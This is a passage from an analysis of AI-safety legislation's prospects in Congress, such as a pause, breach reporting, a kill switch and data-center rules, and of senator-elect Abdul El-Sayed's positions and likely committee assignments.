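The pause and the permanent ban have almost no chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless something much worse than the Hugging Face attack happens. Roll Call described the superintelligence ban's backers as "leading progressives", and they would need the votes of about a third or more of the Republicans in each chamber to override a veto.

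Breach reporting, whistleblower protections and the kill switch have better prospects because Republicans already sponsor bills on all three. Trump might still veto them, but Congress could attach them to the annual defense bill. He vetoed that bill in 2020, and Congress overrode the veto. In return for their support, Republicans may want a federal law that overrides state rules, as the FRONTIER Act would. El-Sayed would then have to decide whether a national reporting rule is worth more than whatever California might do by itself.

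Narrower laws on data centers may be easier still to pass. House members have been advancing the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to shield households from the effects of data centers. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsors the Senate version. El-Sayed has wanted this kind of protection since January.

Public ownership might also have a better chance with Trump than a pause would. Bridge Michigan reported in June that both Sanders and Trump had expressed interest in the idea, and Trump's administration has already taken stakes in private companies. But a stake that the president controls is very different from El-Sayed's publicly chosen boards. It could give Trump more power over AI companies without making them safer.

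### El-Sayed since the election

El-Sayed has kept calling for a pause. On 3 December he responded to a statement in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies supported a faster move to encryption that quantum computers could not break. He said he was glad the companies had issued the warning, but questioned whether businesses "poised to make trillions" should control the technology (Stanton, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout*).

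In a post on X, he also called again for a cabinet-level safety agency, but described its job as monitoring "new and emerging threats" from the industry. In October he had also wanted it to have the power to block releases and order shutdowns. He may not have meant to drop those powers, since this was only a post, but a bill would have to specify whether the agency has them.

El-Sayed's committee assignments, which the Senate usually settles early in a new Congress, will affect how much he can do. The Commerce Committee handles much of the legislation on technology, while the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee would probably consider any proposal for a new safety agency. Peters was the senior Democrat on that committee, but El-Sayed will not inherit his seniority. He may prefer the committee on health, education and labor, where Sanders is the senior member on the Democratic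 side. A seat there would suit his work on Medicare for All and let him take up AI's effect on jobs, but he would have less say over the details of a kill switch or a reporting rule.
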